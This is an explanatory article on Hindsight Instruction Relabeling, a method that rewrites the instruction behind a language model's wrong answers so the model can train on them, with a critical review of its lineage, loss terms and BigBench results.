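# Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) for Language Models

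## Learning from feedback, and the idea of relabelling goals

Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) is a method for fine-tuning language models, or training them further after they have learned to produce text. Zhang, Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley introduced it in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023). A model answers questions, a program checks each answer, and the method then rewrites the instruction to fit the answer the model gave. The model can therefore train on wrong answers as well as right ones.

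One question in the paper lists nine fruits and musical instruments and asks how many are fruits. The correct answer is 6. The model receives the question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If it answers 5, HIR changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" and leaves the question and answer unchanged. Because 5 satisfies the new instruction, the model can train on the example as it would on any worked solution. At test time, the instruction is always to generate a correct answer.

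In the paper's notation, the instruction is p, the question is q and the output is o. The model acts as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, π(o | p, q). HIR trains the policy on both instructions in the hope that it will become better at following the one people care about.

### What the method was meant to improve on

When Zhang and colleagues wrote, the usual way to make a language model follow instructions was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning a policy tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. The best-known recipe for language models comes from Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People judge a sample of outputs, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict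 those judgements as a score r(p, q, o). An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

r(p, q, o) − β · log [ π(o | p, q) / π_ref(o | p, q) ]

Here π_ref is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Without this penalty, a policy trained to maximize the score will eventually find outputs that score well but that nobody wants.

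PPO also needs a value network. The reward model scores a whole answer, but the policy generates that answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so PPO needs a way to estimate which tokens contributed to the score. The value network estimates the reward still to come from an unfinished answer. If the actual reward is higher than the estimate, PPO makes the token choices that followed more likely. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), this network typically has the same architecture as the reward model, and in that paper's experiments it also started from the reward model's weights. A developer doing RLHF therefore has to manage the policy, a copy of the original model, a reward model and a value network, and problems with one can affect another. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable, which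 made the larger models a poor starting point for the value network.

Zhang and colleagues call this approach complex and sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer has to choose by hand. It does have many parts, but how difficult it is to use is more debatable, since *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports stable training from what it describes as a simplistic implementation. The approach is also less complex on the tasks where HIR was tried. A program can check those answers, so the PPO that Zhang and colleagues compared against used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no learned reward model. Compared with that version of PPO, HIR does without the value network and the drift penalty.

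The other approach they wanted to improve on drops most of this machinery. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) call it Final-Answer RL in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. It samples many solutions to each problem, fine-tunes the model on those with correct final answers, and repeats. They ran it at DeepMind on grade-school word problems, with 96 sampled solutions per problem. Starting from a model given only five worked examples in its prompt, it cut the share of wrong final answers from 41.5% to 23.5%. Fine-tuning on human-written solutions reached 22.3%, so Final-Answer RL did nearly as well with only final answers as feedback.

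The filter keeps any solution that reaches the right answer, even if its reasoning is wrong, and the final-answer score doesn't measure this problem. Among correctly answered problems, 19.8% of solutions from the model trained on these filtered solutions contained at least one faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions, though Uesato and colleagues warn that these figures are noisy.

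Zhang and colleagues object instead to the waste of discarding failed samples. If a model solves one problem in ten, training discards nine tenths of what it writes. Problems on which every sample fails contribute nothing, so the hardest ones drop out of training.

This objection fits the loop that Uesato and colleagues describe better than the method they credit for it, the Self-Taught Reasoner of Zelikman and colleagues. When the model fails a problem in *STaR* (2022), the researchers give it the correct answer and prompt it to write a justification. They then fine-tune it on these justifications together with the solutions that were right the first time. The failed problem therefore stays in the training set, and only the failed output is discarded. This method requires knowing the correct answer, whereas HIR keeps the failed output and requires knowing only that it was wrong.

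### Hindsight Experience Replay

The idea of relabelling a failed attempt as a success at a different goal comes from robotics. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm would learn little from this shot except that it does not score. But it is also useful to know that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

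Suppose an engineer sends a robot to point A, but it ends up at point B. The robot's policy chooses each action based on the current state and a goal. At each step, the algorithm records the state, action, next state, goal and reward. The reward is 0 if the robot has met the goal and −1 otherwise, so with A as the goal, every record has a reward of −1.

When the attempt ends, the algorithm identifies the goal that the final state does satisfy, which is B. It stores the steps again with B in place of A and recomputes the rewards, which are now −1 along the way and 0 at the end. Training uses both the original records, in which the moves did not lead to A, and the new ones, which are a complete demonstration of how to reach B.

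This relabelling is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot picks, but not what those actions do. The same motor commands would have carried it to B whatever the engineer had asked for. However, the algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not necessarily choose.

Practice at reaching B helps the robot reach A because one network serves all goals, so what it learns about moving to one place carries over to others. The relabelled goals also get harder automatically as the robot improves. Early on, it moves erratically and reaches only easy places. Later, it reaches places that take some skill, and these become the new goals it trains on.

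The gain is largest when rewards are rare, as Andrychowicz and colleagues show with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a target row. There are 2ⁿ possible rows, more than a trillion when n is above 40, so a learner exploring at random will in practice never reach the target. Because every reward it gets is −1, it can't learn which actions are better. With relabelling, at least half of the replayed attempts contain a success. A standard algorithm solved the problem only up to 13 bits without relabelling, and up to 50 bits with it.

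The same pattern held for a simulated robot arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a spot out of its reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. The standard algorithm nearly mastered all three tasks with relabelling but learned none of them without it. To make the third task easier, the researchers started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. The obvious alternative, rewarding the arm for getting closer to the target, failed on every task in the forms they tried.

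Two of their smaller findings bear on later uses of the idea. Substitute goals worked best when they were states that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and worst when they were states picked at random from the whole of training. Performance fell when they used more than eight substitute goals for each original one, because records with the real goal had become too small a share of the data.

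### From places to sentences

When a robot's goal is a set of coordinates, the goal it achieved is easy to find because it is the position the robot reached. This is harder for instructions in language, because a person or a program has to write a sentence that correctly describes the outcome.

Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) took this step at Google in *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They called their procedure "hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR)", the same name that the Berkeley group used four years later. Their agent pushes coloured objects around in a simulated world until a statement about the scene comes true, for instance that a rubber cyan ball lies behind a green sphere. It earns a reward only when the statement holds. Partial credit was hard to arrange because there is no good measure of how far a scene is from a sentence. When an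 action leaves the instruction unfulfilled, a describing function supplies statements that are true of the resulting scene, and one of these becomes the new instruction. Such a statement can be true of many scenes, whereas a goal in the 2017 method would typically specify a single state.

The learner in that work reads instructions and outputs movements, so it is not a language model. Zhang and colleagues thank Shane Gu, who co-wrote that work, for discussions, but their 2023 paper does not cite it.

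More recent work uses a language model to write the new instruction. *AgentHER* (2026) does this for failed runs of language-model agents. One model reads a summary of what the agent achieved and writes a user request that the run would have fully satisfied. A second model, prompted to be strict, rejects the request unless the record supports every claim in it. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to robots that act on camera images and spoken or written commands. It credits an attempt to the instruction it fulfilled, even if the attempt made no progress on the one the robot was given.

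Zhang and colleagues treat the instruction as the goal and the language model as the policy for reaching it. In their main experiments, a fixed script, rather than a writer, picks the new instruction from two sentences, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. This takes little effort, but it makes the new goal vague. "Point B" identifies one place, whereas "a wrong answer" to the fruit question fits every number except 6.

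### Was HIR the first?

Zhang and colleagues write that, as far as they know, HIR is "the very first algorithm that applies hindsight relabeling to language models". The claim is not literally true, though a narrower version may be.

The clearest counterexample is a paper from a year earlier, *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022). Li and colleagues used a pre-trained language model as the policy of an agent that does household tasks, such as fetching an apple and putting it on the kitchen table. The agent gathers its own experience, a relabelling function assigns a new goal to each failed attempt, and the policy trains on the resulting data. This is hindsight relabelling used to train a policy that began as a language model. The policy produces actions in a simulated home rather than written answers, which is a real difference, but the claim is not limited to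 models that write answers.

*Quark*, which Lu and colleagues released in May 2022, raises a more awkward problem, because it does concern written text and its procedure is very close to HIR's. It trains a model to avoid toxic, repetitive or unwanted negative language. The model generates text, a reward function scores it, and the algorithm sorts the results into bands from worst to best. Each band has its own special token, which the algorithm places in front of the model's input before training on the text that followed. Bad outputs thus serve as correct examples of what to write after the "bad" token, and when the model is used, it always gets the token for the best band. With a sentence in place of the token and two bands instead of several, the method would be very nearly HIR. Zhang and colleagues even suggest a version of HIR for graded rewards with the instruction "give me an answer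 that ranks about 75% in training data", which serves roughly the same purpose as a *Quark* token.

Unlike HIR, *Quark* keeps a penalty for drifting from the original model. Lu and colleagues also relate their work to the Decision Transformer, an earlier method that conditions a policy on the reward it should obtain, and do not present it as relabelling. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Decision Transformer's line of work too but do not cite *Quark*, so the two groups probably developed the same procedure separately, starting from different ideas.

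Lu and colleagues also ran a test that bears on HIR's central premise. They trained one version on only the best band of outputs and discarded the rest, much as Final-Answer RL does. Its probability of toxic output was 0.014, against 0.035 for the version trained on everything. But its text was less varied and less fluent, with a perplexity of 21.9 against 12.7 (lower values mean more fluent text). In that experiment, keeping the bad outputs preserved the quality of the language but did not improve the reward. Reducing toxicity is very different from solving logic puzzles, so the result may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that learning from failures must raise the score.

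The closest paper in time is *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) by Hao Liu and colleagues. They posted it on 6 February 2023, and Zhang and colleagues posted the HIR paper on 10 February. Pieter Abbeel is an author of both papers and of the 2017 robotics paper. Liu and colleagues turn feedback into sentences and show the model a sequence of its outputs, each with a verbal comment on its quality. The first version of their paper cites Hindsight Experience Replay as a motivation. In that version, the model learns to produce only the best output, with the worse outputs and the comments as context. The model thus learns to improve on bad answers, whereas in HIR it learns to reproduce a bad answer when given an instruction that the answer satisfies, which is closer to what the robot does with point B.

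Four days are too few to settle priority, and Liu and colleagues do not strictly relabel goals, so the narrower claim may well be true. HIR appears to be the first method to follow Hindsight Experience Replay by rewriting the plain-English instruction behind a language model's failed answer and training the model to give that answer to the new instruction. Zhang and colleagues still made the broader claim in the version they published at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year, and cited neither *Quark* nor *Chain of Hindsight*.

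## How the algorithm works

### Instructions as goals

In Hindsight Experience Replay, the robot's policy picks each action based on the current state and a goal. Zhang and colleagues fit text generation into the same scheme. The goal is the instruction p. The state is the query q together with whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. The policy is then something every language model already has:

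π(next token | p, q, tokens so far)

The paper also calls the model a "world model", meaning something that predicts how the surroundings will respond to an action. The term makes the setup sound more complicated than it is. When a robot moves its arm, physics determines what happens next, but when a language model picks a token, the next state is just the old text with that token added.

Relabelling is safe when the goal doesn't change what an action does, as with the robot. Text meets this condition exactly, because the answer "5" is the same string whichever instruction preceded it, and it is a wrong answer to the fruit question either way.

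Zhang and colleagues also define a reward that scores how well the output fits the instruction and query, but they note that HIR does not use it. HIR still needs someone or something to judge the output, but it uses the judgement to choose a new instruction, whereas PPO would treat it as a number to maximize.

### The loop

HIR alternates between sampling answers and training on them:

1. Draw random questions from the training set, and have the model answer them under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem".
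2. Add each instruction, question and answer to a stored pool.
3. Draw random batches from the pool, check the answers, and change the instruction wherever the answer does not fit it.
4. Fine-tune the model on these batches, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

The model samples at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 1 it follows its own probabilities. At a temperature near 0, it would almost always choose the most probable token, so repeated attempts at a question would nearly all be identical. Zhang and colleagues chose a fairly high value to imitate the random variation that a reinforcement learner adds to its actions to explore.

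The paper's settings are four "online samples" and ten training epochs per cycle, a batch size of 64, and a constant learning rate of 0.0005. The paper does not explain whether the four samples are answers per question or rounds of sampling. It also does not give the number of cycles, saying only that the two phases alternate "until convergence".

The pool starts empty, and the published algorithm never removes answers from it. Training therefore mixes recent answers with those from earlier, weaker versions of the model. If each cycle adds the same number of answers, and the model gets 10% of them right in the first cycle, 50% in the second and 90% in the third, half the answers in the pool are wrong after the third cycle.

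Uesato and colleagues were more selective, keeping old samples only when they started from a model already fine-tuned on human solutions. When they started from a model prompted with a few worked examples, they dropped old samples because the early solutions contained many reasoning errors that they did not want the model to imitate. That concern matters less for HIR on these tasks, where the target is usually a bare answer such as "(C)". An old wrong answer also remains a valid example of a wrong answer, though the current model may no longer make that mistake.

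Zhang and colleagues' released code follows the same pattern. A single script runs what the instructions describe as "iterative sampling and training" on one task at a time from BigBench, a large collection of test tasks for language models. Each run therefore trains a model for one kind of task, and all the questions in a batch have the same format.

### The relabelling rule

Two functions do the relabelling. The feedback function R judges whether the output fits the instruction, and the relabelling function φ uses that judgement r to pick the new instruction:

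R(p, q, o) = 1 if o is right and p asks for a correct answer, or if o is wrong and p asks for a wrong one; otherwise 0

φ(p, q, o, r) = p if r = 1; the opposite instruction if r = 0

The only instructions are the two from the fruit example. Sampling always uses the instruction to give a correct answer, so the rule keeps that instruction for right answers and replaces it with the other one for wrong answers. p could already be the instruction to give a wrong answer only if the program stored a relabelled example and checked it again, and the rule would then leave the example unchanged.

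The model trains on the "wrong answer" instruction but never has to generate anything under it, so the loop doesn't directly check whether the model has learned what that instruction means.

The general method allows much more informative instructions. For example, a script could use a reward model's score to write an instruction that asks for an answer ranking at about 75%. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. *Quark*, the closest precedent, used five bands of reward in its toxicity experiments. It sorted its whole pool of text again in each cycle, so text that counted as good early in training could fall into a lower band as the model improved.

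They did try one finer instruction, on the object-counting task: "Give me a wrong answer that can be corrected by [plus/minus] [a number]". For the fruit question, an answer of 5 would get "plus 1". This goal is more specific than "a wrong answer", since only one number satisfies it. But it requires a checker that gives the size of the error, which is enough to work out that the correct answer is 6.

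### A worked example

In one of the paper's BigBench questions, three players swap coloured balls. Alice starts with orange, Bob with white and Claire with blue. Alice and Bob swap, then Bob and Claire, then Alice and Bob again. The question is which ball Alice has at the end, and the options are (A) orange, (B) white and (C) blue. The correct answer is (C).

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right twice. The table shows the resulting training examples, each of which also includes the question.

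| Sampled answer | Check | HIR trains on | Final-Answer RL trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C) | Right | "Generate a correct answer to this problem" → (C) | The same example |
| (A) | Wrong | "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" → (A) | Nothing |
| (C) | Right | "Generate a correct answer to this problem" → (C) | The same example |
| (B) | Wrong | "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" → (B) | Nothing |

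HIR gets four examples and Final-Answer RL gets two. Those two examples are identical here, whereas in the work of Uesato and colleagues, two correct samples would usually contain different reasoning. If all four answers had been wrong, HIR would still have had four examples, and Final-Answer RL would have had none.

Zhang and colleagues ran their comparison version of Final-Answer RL on HIR's code with the same hyperparameters. They describe the filter, which removes failures, as the only difference. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of keeping failures, but if an epoch means a full pass through the data, a method that discards half its examples also makes half as many updates to the model.

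### The training loss

Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

L = L_supervised + α · L_contrastive + β · L_entropy

Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.001. (This β has nothing to do with the weight on PPO's drift penalty.)

**The supervised term** is the ordinary loss for fine-tuning on examples, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stored answer under its relabelled instruction. If that probability is 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and it falls towards 0 as the probability approaches 1.

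HIR only works if the model learns to behave differently under the two instructions, and this term alone does not ensure that. The model could ignore the instruction, in which case the examples above would teach it to answer (C) half the time and (A) or (B) the other half, as it already did.

**The contrastive term** is meant to encourage this. It takes one output and compares its probability under its own instruction and question with its probability under the other pairs in the batch:

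L_contrastive = −Σᵢ log [ π(oᵢ | pᵢ, qᵢ) / Σₖ π(oᵢ | pₖ, qₖ) ]

The sum over k includes the output's own pair. Suppose the batch has three pairs, and an output has a probability of 0.6 under its own pair and 0.2 under each of the others. Its share of the total is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6, so the loss is again about 0.51. If training lowered the other two probabilities to 0.05 each, the share would rise to 0.86 and the loss would fall to about 0.15.

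The two losses are both 0.51 only because these three probabilities happen to add up to 1. The contrastive loss depends only on their ratios, so if all three were ten times smaller, it would still be 0.51, while the supervised loss would rise to 2.81. HIR therefore needs the supervised loss to raise the absolute probability of the stored answer.

The contrastive term is meant to teach the model to attend to the instruction, but judging from its formula, it looks poorly suited to this. One problem, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss, is that the question and the instruction change together from pair to pair. The most useful comparison would be the same question with the opposite instruction, but a random batch contains that only by luck. In most comparisons the question differs too, so the model can reduce the loss by attending to the question and ignoring the instruction.

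The other problem is that different questions can have the same answer. Suppose another question in the batch also has the correct answer "(C)". The model should give "(C)" a high probability for both questions, but the contrastive term penalizes this. A model that gave "(C)" a probability of 1 for these two questions and 0 for a third would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. This is worse than the 0.51 in the example above, even though the model's answers are perfect.

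On multiple-choice tasks this should happen often. With three options, "(C)" fits about a third of the pairs whose instruction is to answer correctly and two thirds of those whose instruction is to answer incorrectly. If the batch contains equal numbers of each, "(C)" fits about half of the other pairs, and the term lowers its probability for all of them. The supervised term raises that probability whenever "(C)" is the stored answer, so the net effect is hard to predict and could be harmless in practice. The paper's ablations remove one component of HIR at a time, but none removes this term.

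**The entropy term** discourages the model from settling on one answer too early. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With three options, it is 0 if the model always picks the same one and about 1.10 if it picks each equally often. The training loss subtracts the weighted entropy, so a more even spread lowers the loss and keeps the next round of sampling varied. At a weight of 0.001, moving from certainty to an even spread over three options would reduce the loss by only about 0.001.

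Zhang and colleagues give the formula for this term as Σ 𝒫ₖ log 𝒫ₖ, but two equations earlier they define 𝒫 with two subscripts as a log probability. If 𝒫ₖ were also a log probability, the formula would take the logarithm of a negative number, so they presumably mean a plain probability, as in the standard definition. The meaning of k is also unclear. It would usually range over the possible next tokens at each position, but here the sum runs from 1 to n, which elsewhere seems to be the number of examples in the batch.

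### Label smoothing and partial outputs

Label smoothing changes the target of the supervised term rather than adding a term to the loss. Normally the target gives the stored token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. With standard smoothing of 0.2, the stored token gets about 0.8 and the whole vocabulary shares the remaining 0.2. The model can then no longer reduce its loss by becoming completely certain, so smoothing, like the entropy term, keeps the samples varied.

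Smoothing could also lead the model to write answers that are not among the options. A model that matched the smoothed targets exactly would put about a fifth of its probability at each step on tokens unrelated to the question, so at a temperature of 1 it would sometimes produce such answers. The checker would presumably mark them as wrong, and HIR would then train on them as examples of wrong answers.

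The last component relabels partial outputs. Zhang and colleagues modelled it on Hindsight Experience Replay, which relabels every step of a robot's attempt. The algorithm picks a random position in a stored answer and treats everything before it as part of the input. It then chooses an instruction that fits the remaining words and trains the model to produce those remaining words. For example, one BigBench task is to sort words alphabetically, and a correct answer is "costume counterpart oven". If the cut falls after "costume", the input is the instruction, the question and "costume", and the model learns to continue with "counterpart oven".

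Splitting answers into pieces is meant to give feedback more than once per answer. This would make sense for long outputs if a checker could evaluate each sentence or paragraph, but the checker in these experiments evaluates only the final answer. Every piece of a wrong answer therefore gets the "wrong answer" instruction, and every piece of a right answer gets the other instruction. Supervised training already teaches the model to predict each token from the ones before it, so the splitting seems to add no new feedback. It should mainly give more weight to the ends of answers.

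The entropy term, the smoothing and the partial outputs still seem to matter. Removing any of them lowered accuracy on two of the three tasks where Zhang and colleagues tried it.

### What HIR removes and what it still needs

After training, the model answers test questions without any checking or relabelling. Neither the paper nor the guide to the released code states explicitly which instruction the model is given at this stage, but it is almost certainly "Generate a correct answer to this problem", the instruction used whenever the model generates answers during training.

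Unlike full RLHF, HIR has no reward model, value network or penalty for drifting from the original model. A developer trains one network with a loss close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. The developer must still choose some settings by hand, including the two loss weights, the smoothing and the temperature, so the complaint about hyperparameters that Zhang and colleagues make against PPO also applies to HIR.

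Dropping the drift penalty is fairly safe when a program checks answers against an answer key, because the model has few ways to score well with a bad answer. It would be riskier with the proposed instructions, which are based on a reward model's ranking. If the reward model overrated some outputs, HIR would label them as excellent and train the model to produce them on request. No term in the loss would keep the model close to its original behaviour.

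HIR needs fresh samples in every cycle, which takes computing time that fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers does not. It also needs a checker. In these experiments the checker has the correct answer to every training question, so anyone able to run HIR could instead have fine-tuned the model on those answers directly. HIR would be more clearly useful where a program can judge an answer without being given the right one in advance, for instance by running tests on code.

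## What the BigBench experiments showed

### Twelve tasks and a separate model for each

Zhang and colleagues tested HIR on 12 BigBench tasks. Ten are multiple choice, and the model answers with the letter of an option. The other two, Object Counting and Word Sorting, have no options, so the model writes the answer itself.

The 12 tasks cover eight kinds of puzzle, because two kinds come in three sizes. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, three, five or seven people swap things such as coloured balls. In Logical Deduction, a few clues determine the order of three, five or seven objects, such as books on a shelf, and the model picks the true statement about that order. The remaining multiple-choice tasks ask for a date, the shape that a line of drawing code produces, facts from a small table about penguins, or the colour of an object.

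The experiments used FLAN-T5-large and the smaller FLAN-T5-base. Google had already fine-tuned both to follow instructions, and both have under a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small for a language model. The researchers trained a separate model for each task, using 80% of the task's questions for training and 20% for testing.

This design measures how well a model learns one narrow kind of puzzle from examples. The test questions can be very similar to the training questions. For instance, a program generated the Logical Deduction puzzles, as Alkhairy, Homer and O'Connor (2025) note in *A Semantic Parsing Algorithm to Solve Linear Ordering Problems*. The experiments don't test whether a model trained on one task keeps its other abilities.

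The paper's scores measure only how often the model answers correctly, although its title refers to "better instruction followers". Zhang and colleagues give no results for the instruction to generate a wrong answer, so it is unclear how well the models learned to distinguish it from the instruction to generate a correct one.

### The scores

The table shows the percentage of test questions that FLAN-T5-large answered correctly before training on the task and after training with each method. The averages are recomputed from the paper's scores.

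| Task | Before training | PPO | Final-Answer RL | HIR | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (3) | 29.3 | 35.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (5) | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects (7) | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Logical Deduction (3) | 33.3 | 57.0 | 86.7 | 91.7 | 90.0 |
| Logical Deduction (5) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
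| Logical Deduction (7) | 49.3 | 43.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| Date Understanding | 35.1 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| Object Counting | 31.0 | 33.0 | 56.7 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Geometric Shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Penguins in a Table | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Reasoning about Colored Objects | 20.0 | 30.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| Word Sorting | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
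| **Average** | **26.8** | **34.7** | **56.2** | **67.7** | **64.1** |

HIR has the highest average score, 11.5 points above Final-Answer RL. It beats Final-Answer RL on nine tasks, ties with it on two and loses on one. More than half of the average lead comes from the five- and seven-object tracking tasks. On the other ten tasks, HIR leads by an average of 6.0 points.

The paper's text doesn't always match its table. The text says that HIR beats PPO by 11.2% and Final-Answer RL by 32.6%, but these figures are the wrong way round. The table gives HIR leads of 33.0 points over PPO and 11.5 over Final-Answer RL. The text also says that HIR outperforms all the baselines on Word Sorting, where it ties with Final-Answer RL at 3.4.

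Zhang and colleagues include supervised fine-tuning for reference, since it trains on the correct answer to every question, whereas HIR uses only feedback on whether the model's own answers were right. HIR's average is 3.6 points higher, but only because of the same two tracking tasks, where it leads by 44.2 and 29.2 points. (The paper gives the first figure as 41.2, probably a typing error.) On the other ten tasks, supervised fine-tuning averages about 3 points more than HIR, mostly because it does much better on Word Sorting and Reasoning about Colored Objects.

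HIR came close to supervised fine-tuning with less feedback, which is a good result, though multiple-choice questions make it easier to achieve. Once the model picks the right letter and the checker confirms it, HIR has the same correct answer that supervised fine-tuning would have used. Four random guesses at a three-option question will include the right answer about 80% of the time.

HIR brought FLAN-T5-large, a small model, to about the level of GPT-4 on Logical Deduction. Alkhairy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same kinds of puzzle without training it on them, and it scored 93.0% with three objects, 65.6% with five and 57.0% with seven. But supervised fine-tuning brought FLAN-T5-large to a similar level, so most of the gain came from training on the task rather than from relabelling.

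### The two tracking tasks

The paper's best evidence that training on failures helps comes from the five- and seven-object tracking tasks. Guessing would score 20% and 14% on them, respectively. Supervised fine-tuning scored 17.0% and 13.4%, so it taught the model nothing useful about either task, even though the model got every three-object question right.

A shortage of correct answers can't explain HIR's advantage, because supervised fine-tuning had the correct answer to every training question. Final-Answer RL also had some correct answers to learn from on the five-object task. The model started at 15.6%, so roughly one in six of its answers would have passed the filter at the start, but it still scored 15.6% after training. With the same code and settings, HIR reached 61.2%. The obvious explanation is that HIR learned from the wrong answers it kept, although keeping them may also have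 given it more training updates.

The results for the smaller model make this harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues trained FLAN-T5-base with HIR only, and it did better than FLAN-T5-large on the seven-object task:

| Model trained with HIR | Tracking (3) | Tracking (5) | Tracking (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-base | 100.0 | 36.8 | 68.3 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 100.0 | 61.2 | 42.6 |

The smaller model beats the larger one by 25.7 points with seven objects, and it does far better with seven objects than with five. One would expect the opposite in both cases, but the paper does not comment on either result.

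One possible explanation is that a model makes little progress on these tasks until it learns a method that works. Whether it learns one before training stops would then depend on chance or the length of training. If so, supervised fine-tuning and Final-Answer RL might have succeeded with another random start or more training. Repeated runs would help settle this, but the paper reports only one score per method and task, with no error bars.

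Across all 12 tasks, HIR raised the average score of the smaller model, FLAN-T5-base, from 16.7% to 59.6%. This gain of 42.9 points compares with 40.9 for the larger model, though the paper's text gives nearly the same two gains with the models swapped. The result supports the claim that HIR can work from a weak starting point. However, some of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. FLAN-T5-base scored 0% on Geometric Shapes before training, which is worse than random guessing among the ten options shown in the paper's example. On Word Sorting, HIR reduced the model's score from 1.3% to 0.5%.

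### Small test sets

Some of the differences in the main table amount to only a few questions. BigBench has 300 Logical Deduction puzzles with three objects, according to Alkhairy and colleagues, so a 20% test set contains 60. HIR's 91.7% is therefore 55 correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning's 90.0% is 54. With five objects, the test set has 100 questions, and HIR answered six more correctly than supervised fine-tuning did.

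The scores on Penguins in a Table are consistent with a test set of about 30 questions. If so, Final-Answer RL's only win over HIR is also by one question.

The test sets for other tasks are larger. A standard 20% split has 400 questions for Reasoning about Colored Objects and 750 for the three tracking tasks together, according to *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025). With 400 questions, HIR's 0.8-point lead over Final-Answer RL on coloured objects is about three questions and could easily be chance. The tracking gaps and the 23.6-point gap on Geometric Shapes are much too large to come from the choice of test questions. But a large test set doesn't show how much the score would change if the researchers trained the model again.

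### Were the baselines strong enough?

The PPO baseline was weak. After training, it scored the same as the untrained model on three tasks and lower on two. Zhang and colleagues call its performance "not quite satisfactory" even though they say they tuned it heavily.

PPO used the same settings on all 12 tasks, and these were the best of 16 combinations tried on a single task. The combinations paired four learning rates, between 0.0001 and 0.1, with four weights for the drift penalty. The best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so an even lower one might have worked better. PPO also updated only two of the model's layers, while no such restriction is listed for HIR or Final-Answer RL. This PPO setup could learn, since it reached 90.5% on Date Understanding, but HIR's 33-point lead over it is weak evidence that HIR is better than PPO in general.

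Final-Answer RL is a much fairer comparison because it shares HIR's code and settings. But the paper does not explain how Zhang and colleagues chose those settings, which may suit HIR better. It also describes no validation set, a group of questions separate from the training and test sets that is used for choosing settings. If the researchers chose the settings using test scores, HIR's results would be somewhat inflated.

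Supervised fine-tuning's failure on the two tracking tasks is hard to interpret because the paper gives no settings for it, such as how long it ran or whether it used label smoothing.

### Which parts of HIR mattered

Zhang and colleagues also removed three components of HIR one at a time. Final-Answer RL belongs in the same table because it is essentially HIR without the wrong answers, though they didn't present it as part of this test.

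| Version | Geometric Shapes | Tracking (3) | Logical Deduction (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Without partial outputs | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy term | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Without wrong answers (Final-Answer RL) | 66.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

On Logical Deduction, removing the wrong answers lowers the score by 5 points, or three questions. Removing label smoothing, which stops the model from becoming too certain, lowers it by 68 points and leaves the model below its score before training. On this task, the supporting components matter far more than the relabelling that gives HIR its name. On Geometric Shapes, the wrong answers matter more than smoothing or partial outputs, but less than the entropy term.

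Removing the entropy term roughly halves accuracy on two tasks, a surprisingly large effect given the term's tiny weight. Perhaps keeping the samples slightly more varied early on makes a big difference later, or perhaps the term is larger in the code than the formula suggests. HIR's results may also vary a lot from run to run, and the versions without the term may have scored low by chance. One run of each version isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

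If the effects are real, HIR is quite sensitive to its settings, as Zhang and colleagues say PPO is.

### Free answers and finer feedback

In the limitations section of the conference version, Zhang and colleagues write that they mainly tested HIR on reasoning tasks, where a script can check the answer. A script can't judge open-ended writing such as a story, so people or a reward model would need to give the feedback. They say that when they developed HIR, there was no powerful open-source base model for trying this.

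They also acknowledge that HIR does not match supervised fine-tuning on the two free-answer tasks, and suggest that long outputs may be too hard for FLAN-T5 to learn without being given correct answers. This is plausible for Word Sorting, where the model must write a whole list and gets no credit for a nearly correct one. If almost every attempt fails, HIR collects many examples of wrong lists and hardly any of right ones. Word Sorting also remains difficult for some newer small models. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026), versions of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B scored 89–98% on five- and seven-object tracking but only 36–40% on Word Sorting.

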